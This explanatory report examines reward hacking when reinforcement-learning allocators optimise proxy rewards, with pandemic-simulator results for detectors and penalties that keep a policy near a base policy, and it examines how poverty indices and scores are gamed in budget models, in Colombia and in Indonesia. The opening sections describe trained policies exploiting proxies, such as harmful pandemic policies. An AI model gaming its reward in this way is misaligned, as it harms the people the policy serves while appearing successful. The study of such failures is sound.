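The pandemic experiment had 13 policies, of which one researcher had labelled six problematic and seven acceptable, giving 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. One detector used the average difference in behaviour between a policy and a trusted one over a run, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It gave the problematic policy the higher warning score in only 19 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Another detector used the range of differences within a run, measured by the Hellinger distance, and ranked 37 pairs correctly. The range probably worked better because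 the harmful policies departed sharply from the trusted one at only a few moments, such as the start of an outbreak, which an average hides.

The range detector did little better than guessing on the traffic reward that measured speed only near the merge. Every detector tested did poorly on at least one task, so a ministry would need to know roughly what kind of fault to expect before choosing one. Detectors of this type also respond to any unusual behaviour, including improvements.

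### Staying close to an existing policy

A designer can keep the new policy close to one that already works tolerably well, instead of looking for harmful policies after training. *Correlated Proxies* calls the existing policy the base policy and uses it as the reference policy in its test for reward hacking. The test covers only reasonable proxies, which are positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy.

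Average speed is a reasonable proxy in this sense, because faster traffic goes with shorter journeys when cars drive as people usually do. This correlation no longer holds when cars stop indefinitely on slip roads, which human drivers hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for average speed because they measured it in runs of their own trained policies. The result of such a check therefore depends on whose behaviour produced the data.

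From this definition follows a guaranteed minimum for the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its own reward. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. To calculate it, one squares each share under the new policy, divides by the matching share under the base policy, adds up the results and subtracts 1.

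Suppose r is 0.8, and clinics lack nurses in 1% of the situations that arise under the ministry's current policy. If a new policy raises that share to 2% and otherwise keeps the same mix of situations, χ² is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the new policy raises the share to 50%, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 2.95 standard deviations. The guarantee doesn't cover situations that never arise under the current policy, so it can't support a programme unlike anything the ministry has tried.

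χ² here compares situations as well as actions, which matters because small differences in action can add up. Comparing only the actions that the two policies choose in a given situation would be easier, but it could miss this effect. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time ended with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Likewise, a budget that trimmed pump maintenance slightly each year would resemble the old one every year until the pumps failed. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalties on differences in action, in almost any form, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward.

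The following table gives the median pandemic results from five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. KL divergence is an alternative to χ² that gives a smaller penalty when a rare situation becomes common. If a situation becomes a hundred times as frequent, its penalty per visit is about 4.6 with KL and about 100 with χ².

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| On the true reward itself | −2.65 |
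| Proxy, with a KL penalty on situations | −10.24 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on situations | −10.68 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −11.17 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on situations and actions | −11.73 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on actions only | −12.20 |
| None (base policy) | −12.26 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on actions only | −12.29 |
| Proxy, with no penalty | −29.57 |

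Training on the proxy reward without a penalty gave far worse results than keeping the base policy. The best penalty prevented this and improved on the base policy by 2.02 points, about a fifth of the 9.61-point gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. Penalties on actions alone were safe but brought little improvement, because they kept the policy close to the base policy. Across the simulators, χ² penalties did as well as KL penalties or better in most cases, but KL gave the best result in the pandemic simulator.

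A ministry may not be able to achieve even that modest gain, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a ministry cannot do. The theory gives a value based on r, but estimating r also requires some measurements of the true objective. The method also penalizes departures from the existing policy, so if past budgets neglected remote districts, the penalty would make it harder for the allocator to start serving them.

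### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues keep the idea of a base policy but stop treating the proxy as the best available guess. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the new policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards is worst for it. This gives a sharper minimum:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

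When r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.5, the newer formula gives a minimum true gain of 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 from the formula in *Correlated Proxies*. Both minimums become positive at the same point, so the newer formula guarantees a larger gain, but only for policies that already had a guaranteed gain under the older one.

They also developed a version for designers who can list the relevant goals but don't know their weights. It considers only weighted sums of the listed goals, which excludes absurd rewards, and the designer can see from the worst set of weights where the policy is most vulnerable. For the ministry, the worst set might put a high weight on water if the policy has done little to improve it.

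Liu and colleagues tested the policies in the pandemic simulator with 1,000 sets of weights at each of several levels of correlation. The general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variation over a wide range of levels, while the version with listed goals had the best average when the correlation was between about 0.7 and 0.9. In their worst-case tests, the version with listed goals performed worse once the weights could also fall on goals missing from the proxy, while the general version performed almost as well as before. A ministry that is unsure how much water matters could use the list, but the list offers less protection if the ministry left water off it.

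All these methods rely on a second neural network, which estimates χ² by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the training schedule in *Correlated Proxies* left this network undertrained, so policies still entered situations the base policy never met. In the pandemic simulator, Liu and colleagues' own network detected no such situations for any policy. They suggest it may have missed rare ones, in which case the estimated χ² would be too low and the guarantee wouldn't hold.

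### Asking people to compare outcomes

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses human preferences to correct a proxy reward. Its method trains a policy on the proxy, then asks people whether a run of that policy or a run of a reference policy is better. A neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. If people prefer the run that the proxy scored lower, the method mainly reduces the reward for the other run, on the assumption that proxies usually err by rewarding bad behaviour.

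This correction could restore a goal that the designer forgot. If officials consistently disliked simulated runs in which restrictions came before any visible outbreak, the correction would penalise early restrictions, even if the reward had no term for political cost. In the pandemic simulator, the method beat every alternative after two rounds of correction and ended up outperforming the reference policy, which imitated real pandemic strategies. It also worked in tests with a randomly initialised reference policy, so it depends less on a good reference policy than the penalties do.

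However, a program, not officials or citizens, produced the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. These simulated judges gave political cost its correct weight on average, whereas real people would first have to notice the problem in a record of 192 decisions. A ministry's judges would have the harder task of comparing ten-year histories of twenty districts. They could not object to untreated illness if the histories showed only schools and electricity.

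The method can also stop too early. Once the new policy is better than the reference policy and the proxy also ranks it higher, further comparisons do little to change the reward. The paper constructs a small example in which the repaired reward leads to a policy that is better than the reference but not the best available.

### A human development index as the reward

The Human Development Index (HDI), which is closely related to the MPI and also published by UNDP, combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for a country. Bäckvall and Johansson used a modified version of it as a reward in PyWorld3, a Python version of World3, the model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution behind the book *The Limits to Growth*. They compared it with a modified Human Sustainable Development Index, which also accounts for the environment. Their program controlled two settings,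 one for consumption and one for capital. It chose these settings by simulating possible futures and using a neural network to estimate the value of the states it reached.

The policy that maximised the HDI used up resources faster. The one that maximised the sustainable index kept the population higher and delayed the collapse of society. Population and the date of collapse are measured separately from the index, so the result shows more than that rewarding sustainability produces more sustainable results.

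One explanation is that the HDI has no environmental term. Another is that the policy's objective gave too little weight to later years, because a collapse eventually lowers life expectancy and income as well. Suppose one plan holds the index at 0.8 for 40 years and then at 0.3 for 60, while another holds it at 0.65 for all 100 years. Without discounting, the steady plan scores higher, 65 to 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plan that ends in collapse scores higher, 14.7 to 12.9. A designer could prevent the collapse in this example by adding an environmental term or by discounting less.

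The length of time over which a reward is counted can make up for a term missing from it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to divide a common pool among human players, with the players' total earnings over all rounds as the reward. If the pool runs dry, the game ends and nobody earns any more, so the allocator is rewarded for preserving it even without a separate term for sustainability. However, this total does not depend on how the money is divided.

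The MPI has no environmental term either. A borehole that gives a village clean water lowers the index now, even if it drains the aquifer within fifteen years. An allocator trained over a ten-year horizon would receive no extra reward for choosing a borehole that lasts longer.

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, had already applied reinforcement learning to models that link human societies with the Earth's physical systems. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* uses World3 without a learned policy. It searches for the best settings of seven policy levers over 100 years, with two objectives, a human welfare index and the ecological footprint. It also adjusts 55 of the model's constants to fit historical data more closely. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that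 the model will respond correctly to policies that no government has tried, which are the ones an optimiser is likely to find.

### When the simulated people learn too

In the pandemic simulator, a change of stage directly affects how the simulated people behave. Real people look for ways around rules, and some economic simulators reproduce this by letting the workers learn along with the government. The workers pursue their own interests under the current policy, while the government adjusts the policy to raise its own reward. Training is then much less stable, because each policy change alters which behaviour benefits the workers, and their response in turn changes the policy's effect.

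Suppose the government's reward is equality multiplied by productivity, and the government sets an income tax of 40% on the first $100 earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns $100 in each of two years pays $80 in total. If the worker can shift all the income into one year, the tax falls to $50. Here people are gaming the tax, and a simulator can reveal this only if its workers can choose when they earn.

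A poverty budget can be gamed in similar ways. For example, a district might postpone repairs to its water system until the next budget is settled. Whether simulated officials would find this trick depends on the choices the programmer gives them and what the programmer assumes they want.

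## Simulated poverty budgets built on survey and spending data

Household surveys record which deprivations people have together, so researchers can use them to work out whom a poverty index would favour. Hamie, Hlasny and Jouni (2024) came closest to the ministry's problem in *Multidimensional Poverty Alleviation*, written at the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA). They worked out which deprivations five Arab governments should end to bring a multidimensional index down to a target. A fixed rule produced all their results, so this was not reinforcement learning.

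### Four models of a poverty budget

The surveys come from Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Mauritania and Tunisia. The index has fourteen indicators, and a household is poor if its deprivation score is above 20%.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Education | School attendance, adults' schooling, schooling gap | 1/12 |
| Health and nutrition | Child mortality, child nutrition, early pregnancy | 1/12 |
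| Housing | Overcrowding, type of dwelling | 1/12 |
| Access to services | Water, sanitation, electricity | 1/18 |
| Assets | Communication, livelihood, mobility | 1/18 |

Some standards are higher than in the global MPI. A household is deprived in adults' schooling unless someone aged 19 or over has finished secondary school, and it has a schooling gap if a child is two or more grades behind. But a household that lacks clean water, decent sanitation and electricity scores only 3/18, or 17%, so it doesn't count as poor unless it has another deprivation.

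Hamie and colleagues describe four models. The first is a simple rule that calculates each indicator's contribution to the index, which is its weight times the share of people who are both poor and deprived in it. The rule then removes the deprivation that contributes most, one household at a time, starting with the households that have the highest deprivation scores. It switches indicators when another becomes the largest contributor and stops once the index reaches the target. A variant picks at random among poor households with the deprivation, and neither version includes costs.

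The second model minimizes the cost of reaching the target. Ending a deprivation has a fixed cost for each indicator, and the government has a spending limit for each. In this model, the government knows every household's deprivations and can give each household exactly what it lacks.

In the third model, the government lacks that knowledge. It decides how much to spend on each indicator in each region, and every household there that is deprived in that indicator has the same chance of benefiting. If 1,000 households in a region lack clean water and the money covers 250, each has a 25% chance, whether or not it is poor. The fourth model keeps this lottery for public goods such as water mains. For things that households can obtain themselves, it directs aid to groups of households with similar incomes and deprivations.

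Hamie and colleagues ran only the first model and left the others to a later paper. They conclude that programmes are much less cost-effective when governments cannot identify who needs what. This conclusion is plausible, but they report no results from the models that would test it.

An allocator trained on this index would probably behave more like the second model, because looking for the cheapest way to lower the index would follow the incentive to help people near the poverty cutoff. The first model works against that incentive by starting with the highest scores.

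### Which deprivations the rule ends

In one exercise, the target was to halve each country's 2015 index by 2030. The index had already fallen in some countries by the latest survey, so the remaining cut ranged from 20% in Algeria to 50% in Mauritania. In Algeria, Iraq and Tunisia, the rule reached the target by ending deprivations in education alone. Egypt also needed improvements in mobility assets, and Mauritania needed improvements in about ten of the fourteen indicators.

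A household is deprived in mobility assets if it has no car, truck, motorbike or bicycle, so Egypt could meet its target on paper by providing schooling and bicycles.

Halving the index is also easier than halving the share of people in poverty, which is the United Nations goal behind the exercise. In Mauritania, the rule halves the index but lowers the share of people in poverty only from 88.5% to 71%. In Iraq, the index falls by 42% and the share by about a quarter, from 40% to 29.8%.

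The other exercise started from each country's first survey and used the index from its second survey as the target. The rule closed schooling gaps in all five countries. In the middle-income countries it also improved school attendance, overcrowding and mobility assets. It typically left water, sanitation, electricity, child nutrition, child mortality and early pregnancy unchanged.

The weights explain part of this pattern, because a schooling gap counts 1.5 times as much as a lack of clean water. Suppose 15% of the population are poor and have a schooling gap, while 12% are poor and lack clean water. These deprivations contribute 0.0125 and 0.0067 to the index, so the rule targets schooling until only 8% are poor and have a gap. If the index reaches the target before then, nobody gains access to clean water.

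Censoring can also reduce water's contribution to the index when no household has gained clean water. For example, a household with a schooling gap, an overcrowded home and no clean water scores 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/18, or 22%, and counts as poor. When the child catches up at school, the score falls to 14%. The household no longer counts as poor, so the index no longer includes its overcrowding and lack of water.

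### Two routes to the same index

The second exercise can be compared with what really happened, because the real and simulated countries end with the same MPI. The table gives the changes between surveys in percentage points.

| Country | Headcount, observed | Headcount, rule | Intensity, observed | Intensity, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | −16.2 | −10.7 | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| Egypt | −2.9 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
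| Iraq | −11 | −1 | −3 | −8 |
| Mauritania | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| Tunisia | −6.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 | −5.1 |

The contrast is sharpest in Iraq, where the headcount actually fell from 51% to 40% and the intensity from 33% to 30%. Under the rule, the headcount would have fallen only to 49%, but the intensity would have fallen to 24%. Both results give an MPI of 0.12. A public that cares most about the worst-off might prefer the rule's result, while one that wants as few poor people as possible would prefer the actual result. An allocator rewarded with the MPI would choose whichever cost less.

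Egypt is the exception, since the rule lowered its headcount by more than the observed change. Hamie and colleagues suggest that many poor Egyptians live close to the cutoff, because Egypt had the lowest intensity at the start. That can't be the whole explanation, because intensity was nearly as low in Algeria (28.8%, compared with 28.1% in Egypt), where the rule lowered the headcount by less than the observed change. Some of the observed change in Egypt may also come from differences between the questionnaires, since the 2014 data came from a health survey and the 2018 data from a household spending survey.

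These results do not show that the rule would outperform a real government. In the simulation, the rule ended deprivations at no cost and nobody's situation got worse, whereas real governments had to fund what they did and cope with political unrest.

### Costs, independence and waste

Hamie and colleagues present their results as pointing to more cost-effective ways of reducing poverty, but their model contains no costs. It can show that a country could reach its target by improving a few indicators, but not that doing so would be cheap. The simulation ends a deprivation in adults' schooling by changing a 1 to a 0 in a table, whereas in a real household an adult has to finish secondary school, or the family has to wait for a child to grow up and do so.

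The other three models include costs but assume that each additional household costs the same as the last. In practice, the first children to return to school may need only a bus, while the last may be working, disabled or several hours from the nearest classroom. An allocator trained on constant costs would underestimate the cost of reaching these remaining children and could keep funding education long after spending on water would do more good.

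All four models also treat the indicators as independent, so in the models, feeding a child never helps that child at school. If hunger keeps children two grades behind, the rule sends money to schools without reducing the hunger.

The paper's comparison of the models counts as wasted both aid that reaches a poor household without lifting it out of poverty and aid to deprived households that are not poor. Most of the help in the simulated Iraq would therefore count as waste, even though it lowered the index by as much as the country's real progress did. Feeding the hungry person in Dawit's household would also count as waste, because the household would still be poor. The label accurately describes effects on the headcount, but turning it into a penalty in the reward would give the allocator a new incentive to avoid the poorest people.

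### Efficient focus or neglected needs

An earlier version of the study, *Informing Policies Amid Multidimensional Poverty Changes* (Hamie, Jouni and colleagues, 2024), gives the plainest defence of concentrating on a few indicators. It argues that the most efficient way to reduce multidimensional poverty does not require action on every indicator, and that such models can help planners avoid wasting resources on "non-critical dimensions of wellbeing". There is a good case for this, since budgets are small, a ministry that spreads money over fourteen indicators may achieve little in any of them, and education can improve people's health and earnings for decades.

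The opposing view is that a country could meet its target while people still lack basic necessities. In the model, an indicator is "non-critical" if it contributes little to the index, and that contribution depends on the weights and the cutoff as well as on people's needs. ESCWA's *Multidimensional poverty* (2025) calls health and nutrition a critical area of concern in Egypt, yet the rule reaches Egypt's target without improving either. The brief also reports serious gaps in the quality of education, which supports prioritizing schools but not the idea that schools and bicycles are enough.

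Between the two survey rounds, the index fell by 28% to 47% in Algeria, Egypt and Tunisia, while the share of people without adequate drinking water rose in all three. The model rules out such a rise, but it could happen under a real budget. If the ministry pays for schools by cutting pump maintenance, access to adequate water may get worse, much as the theory of omitted dimensions predicts for a goal with no weight.

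Evidence from outside the index could decide between the two views. A government could introduce the education-first plan in some districts before others, then measure water, nutrition and child deaths among everyone there, including people who no longer count as poor. If those problems also declined faster in the early districts, the narrow focus would have helped beyond education. If they didn't, the index would have shown progress while people remained hungry and without clean water. The ministry would also need real costs, since the plan is efficient only if spending the same money elsewhere would not have achieved more.

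The target also matters, because Hamie and colleagues' rule stops when it reaches the target, whereas a reinforcement-learning allocator keeps spending as long as it can raise its return. The allocator would eventually fund water if it had enough money, but if the budget ran out first, it could neglect water just as the rule does.

### Use by governments

ESCWA has added an optimisation module to the online tool it offers governments for designing poverty indices. ESCWA's *Optimized multidimensional poverty reduction subject to aid targeting and tailoring* (2023) describes versions in which the user sets how inefficiently aid is delivered and how much recipients misuse it. An earlier version, in ESCWA's *Optimization model(s) development for MPI poverty reduction*, used a 2019 survey of 38,929 households in Lebanon. ESCWA's *The strategy for optimally allocating resources* (2023) proposes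 a similar model to guide the Palestinian budget.

At a workshop in Baghdad in January 2024, Iraq's planning ministry and ESCWA began work on a strategy for reducing the national MPI (ESCWA, 2024). In Mauritania, which has gone further, the economy ministry and statistics office worked with ESCWA on an optimisation plan. This led to an agreement to develop the models into a comprehensive poverty reduction plan.

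In *From Poverty Measurement To Poverty Reduction in the Arab Region*, Oldiges (2024), an ESCWA official, lists Mauritania's ambitions. The country wants its simulations to include past trends and spending elasticities, which measure how much an indicator changes when spending on it changes by 1%. Good elasticities would clearly improve on simulations that end deprivations at no cost. Mauritania also plans to collect the index's indicators in its yearly labour force survey, so officials would not have to wait years for new data. It also wants to link its social registry to the indicators and use them to choose who receives benefits, which would give households a reason to appear deprived.

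Oldiges also lists the tool's rules, one of which is to focus on the poorest rather than on people close to the cutoff. The MPI does not require this, so ESCWA had to add it. A ministry that replaced the tool with a policy trained on the MPI alone would lose that protection, even though the index stayed the same.

The ESCWA documents describe workshops, training and plans. They do not report how any government's budget changed as a result, or whether poverty then fell faster.

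### When one improvement brings another

Another group of models drops the assumption that indicators are independent. Policy Priority Inference, associated mainly with Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda, simulates how a government divides money among many policy areas. Its founding paper is *How do governments determine policy priorities?* (Castañeda, Chávez-Juárez and Guerrero, 2018).

The simulated government gives money to officials, each responsible for one indicator. Officials can spend the money on their task or keep some of it for themselves, and stronger monitoring makes punishment more likely. Spillovers connect the indicators, so progress in one can improve another. As *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) explains, these spillovers encourage free-riding. For example, an official in charge of school attendance can keep some of the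 funds while better roads bring more children to class.

Researchers enter the starting indicators, the targets and a table of spillovers, and the model estimates how the government divided its resources. To study the past, they assume that a country's final indicators were its government's targets. *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019) acknowledges that this is "not ideal". For example, if a drought kept hunger high, this assumption could imply that the government had never aimed to reduce it by much.

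The estimates also cover only the part of the budget that transforms an indicator. Castañeda and colleagues point out that Germany may spend heavily on infrastructure without needing to spend much on transforming it. A ministry's allocator would also have to fund maintenance, because a district with working wells still needs money to keep them running.

In *Development acupuncture*, Stojkoski, Lopez-Calva and colleagues (2025) applied the method to poverty in Ethiopia. They used the ten indicators of the global MPI but gave them equal weights and counted anyone with at least one deprivation as poor. Their index is therefore the average share of the ten deprivations that people have. In 2019 it was 0.567, or about 5.7 deprivations per person.

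They estimated the connections between indicators from how often deprivations occur in the same household. In their simplified account, the first spillover from indicator *j* to indicator *i* is

spillover to *i* = r × Φᵢⱼ × direct change in *j*

Here Φᵢⱼ is the share of people deprived in *j* who are also deprived in *i*, and r is the spillover rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a housing programme reduces the share of people in inadequate housing by 10 percentage points, and 80% of people in such housing also cook with wood or similar fuels. If r is 0.7, then even without any stoves being supplied, the share using those fuels falls by 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6 points.

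Stojkoski and colleagues then projected Ethiopia's index to 2030, holding average government spending and the quality of governance constant.

| Spillover rate r | Projected index in 2030 | Fall from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.464 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.109 |

At a rate of 0.7, about two-thirds of the projected fall depends on spillovers. Asset deprivation falls most at rates of 0 and 0.3, and schooling deprivation falls most at 0.7 and 1.

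The researchers chose 0.7 because it best reproduced the changes between 2011 and 2019. This fit is some evidence for the rate, but it can't distinguish spillovers from a common cause. If rising incomes let families buy stoves and mend their roofs in the same years, a model without household incomes may count the stoves as a spillover from the roofs. Stojkoski and colleagues state that their connections are not causal.

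A World Bank blog post by the same researchers, *Development acupuncture (Part II)*, is less careful, presenting the small fall at a rate of zero as a sign of the drawbacks of isolated policies. But the projections differ in how strongly deprivations affect one another, not in how well the government coordinates its programmes, so a ministry can't raise r to 0.7 just by planning housing and energy together.

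A wrong spillover rate can change how an allocator divides the budget. Suppose $1 million spent on housing directly lowers the index by 0.010, while the same sum spent on cooking fuel lowers it by 0.011. Without spillovers, fuel is the better choice. Let r be 0.7, and suppose that 80% of people in inadequate housing lack clean fuel, while only 40% of those without clean fuel have inadequate housing. Counting the first round of spillovers, housing lowers the index by 0.0156 and fuel by 0.0141, so housing is the better choice. If the spillovers don't exist, the allocator has chosen the worse programme because of an error in its simulator, even with a perfect reward.

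This error is especially likely with cooking fuel. Across the 67 countries in the study, cooking fuel is typically the indicator that would receive the most spillovers, and child mortality the fewest. Stojkoski and colleagues found that indicators expected to receive more spillovers did tend to improve faster, but they warn that this is no reason to leave such an indicator out of a programme. Their simulator does not include that warning, so an allocator trained in it could spend less on stoves because simulated cooking-fuel deprivation would fall anyway.

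Spillovers also bear on the dispute about Hamie and colleagues' results. An education-first plan would reach many of the needs it does not appear to address if better schooling improved nutrition and sanitation at the Ethiopian rate, but not if the true rate is near zero. Causal estimates like the one discussed earlier, of how household consumption affects children's height, could narrow the range of plausible rates, ideally using programmes that changed one thing at a time.

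### Whose reward is it?

Policy Priority Inference gives its simulated officials interests of their own, and simulations of homelessness in Barcelona do the same for the people a policy is meant to help.

Anyone in Barcelona can get emergency treatment, but primary care requires registration as a resident. People without an address can register through social services, yet many don't, often because they distrust social workers. *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) simulates a proposal to drop the registration requirement.

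Their model turns the capability approach into a Markov decision process, in which capabilities are the actions open to a person. The reward comes from that person's needs and values, as in the earlier paper by Aguilera and colleagues.

The earlier paper illustrates this with two sick people, one registered and one not. Seeing a doctor is worth +10 to each of them and going without is worth −10, but only the registered person can see one. Their outcomes differ solely because of the law.

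The later simulation places 8 or 16 homeless people and 15 social workers on a grid of 49 squares. A person's health declines at every step they go without care. Under the current rules, an unregistered person has to meet a social worker twice before seeing a doctor. Restoring a capability brings a small reward, and ending up in hospital brings a large penalty. The simulated people learn by trial and error, and those who distrust social workers take longer routes to recovery.

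Without the registration requirement, more of them stayed healthy and public costs were lower. This is weak evidence about the real city, because the result follows closely from the set-up, in which the current rules block unregistered people from care and a hospital admission costs €1,000, compared with €30 for a doctor's visit. The behavioural data are also synthetic, although the researchers matched them to overall statistics from local charities.

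The reward in this model describes what homeless people want, but the ministry could easily misread it as what the city should achieve. Researchers can test the description by comparing simulated and real behaviour. If real people approach social workers more often than simulated ones do, the numbers in the reward are wrong. The allocator's reward is a decision about public goals, which records of people's behaviour cannot settle.

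Using values that predict people's behaviour as the reward for an allocator could do harm. Suppose a visit from a social worker is worth 0.1 to a trusting person and −0.2 to a distrustful one. Those values might predict very well who opens the door. But an allocator trained to maximise their total would send every visit to trusting people, unless its reward also counted the hospital stays that could follow for people who got no visits. It would withdraw help from distrustful people, who are the hardest to reach because past experience has taught them to avoid it.

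Aguilera and colleagues avoid this mistake by judging the policy with a separate measure, based on which actions each person can take. For affiliation, the capability to live and engage with others, being able to see a doctor has a weight of 0.2 and being able to engage with social services has a weight of 0.8, so someone who can only see a doctor scores 0.2. In a simulation, unlike in a household survey, the programmer knows exactly which actions are possible.

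A city could use this measure as an allocator's reward, though it would have to defend the weights, which the researchers took from local experts. It would also need to reward what people do. Once the registration requirement is gone, a distrustful person who never sees a doctor has the same option to see one as a person who goes every month, so an allocator rewarded only for options would gain nothing by building trust. This is a good reason to report health, registration and costs alongside capabilities, as Aguilera and colleagues do.

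## How people and officials respond when a poverty score decides who gets help

Survey answers are less reliable when a family's benefits depend on them. Many governments choose who receives aid with a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as roofing, appliances and schooling. These tests make many mistakes even in surveys that don't affect benefits. Yamin cites figures from nine African countries, where basic versions missed 72% of poor households on average, and 37% of the households they selected were not poor.

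A fixed formula adds to these mistakes when families hide assets, as in the earlier bicycle example. If many families hide their televisions, reported television ownership becomes a poorer guide to income.

### Retraining on gamed data

If families hide their televisions to look poorer, retraining the allocator on each new survey could lead it to stop using television ownership to judge who is poor. But families who never had a television would then lose a sign that had correctly identified them as poor, and other families could start hiding something else.

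Gaming the poverty score can also distort the allocator's reward. Suppose families hide their radios until they are enrolled in a programme and then bring them out. Reported poverty would fall after every grant, even if the grant did nothing, so an allocator rewarded for that fall would learn to send money wherever families hide the most. If families instead kept hiding their radios to stay enrolled, the grants would appear to have failed, and the allocator might withdraw money that was helping.

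A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) shows how slowly retraining can work. A rule sets each person's payment based on three behaviours, and the behaviour that best predicts the right payment is also the easiest to fake. The table gives each rule's average squared error after people have responded to it.

| Rule | Error after people respond |
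|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on honest data | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Retrained three times | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Rule designed to anticipate gaming | 1.94 |

When people behaved honestly, the first rule's error was only 0.27. Giving everyone the same payment would produce an error of about 10, so the first two rules were far worse than no targeting. The retrained rules in the table used data from every earlier round. When retrained on only the latest round, the rules alternated between relying on the easily faked behaviour and discounting it, and never settled.

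The researchers chose these numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the results don't indicate how large the errors would be in real programmes. The number of rounds is more worrying, because a ministry that interviews households every three years would need nine years to retrain three times.

Gaming can also improve a rule if the people who should receive the most find it easiest to game, because gaming then identifies them. A requirement to queue all day may work this way, since people with low wages lose less pay by queuing. Hiding assets or altering records probably doesn't, because better-off families often have better connections.

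### Colombia's known formula

In the 1990s Colombia built a register called SISBEN to select people for social programmes. Interviewers asked about each family's utilities, housing, members and education, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with scores of 47 or less could receive subsidised health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers.

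Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the poverty score formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores bunched just below the eligibility threshold of 47, and the number of people dropped sharply just above it. This drop grew over time. Camacho and Conover found no such drop when they applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, so the 1999 recession is an unlikely explanation.

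Much of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than individual families, manipulated the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below 47. In most records the score matched the answers, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the cheating. This match suggests that the cheats usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the score.

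In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Local politics seems to have driven much of the cheating. Before officials knew the formula, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and many municipalities held unusually many interviews shortly before elections. Once the formula was known, the gap at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer. In the six months before an election, a one-standard-deviation increase in political competition went with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the gap. Competition made no difference to the gap in the preceding six months or in the same months of the previous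 year. This pattern is consistent with politicians buying votes. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run again later. The published version of the study, *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011), calls the timing of the interviews strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt.

Municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation had slightly smaller gaps. This evidence is weaker because it compares different municipalities, which may also differ in other ways.

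Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of the three million may have needed the insurance, and in those cases the cheating corrected mistakes in the formula. But a mayor who wants votes has no particular reason to choose the poorest families. Giving aid to the wrong people may also cause social harm. Yamin cites a study of an Indonesian cash transfer in which payments to ineligible households were associated with higher crime and less participation in community groups.

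### Indonesia's extra question

Indonesia's experience is more encouraging. Its 2015 targeting census covered 25 million households, and the government let researchers randomly vary the questions among the 34 provinces. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) had interviewers ask households in about half the provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and households in the other half how many rooms they had. The researchers varied a second question in the same way, asking about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet.

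About six months later, a separate national survey that played no part in deciding benefits asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. Even so, households in the provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points, or about 15%, less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. A year later the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

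Families had apparently hidden their televisions rather than stopped buying them. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to reduce ownership by 15% in six months. Retailers' figures showed no fall, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 4%. Phone companies' records showed no clear fall in active SIM cards either, although that estimate was less precise.

Changes in what people buy can do more harm than false answers. If families went without toilets to keep their benefits, the programme would create the deprivation it was supposed to end. People boarded up their windows to avoid Britain's old window tax, for example. But that tax depended on a single visible item, while Indonesia used 34 housing characteristics and assets in a secret formula, so families could only guess how much each answer mattered. They seem to have guessed well, because Banerjee and colleagues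 calculate that hiding a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

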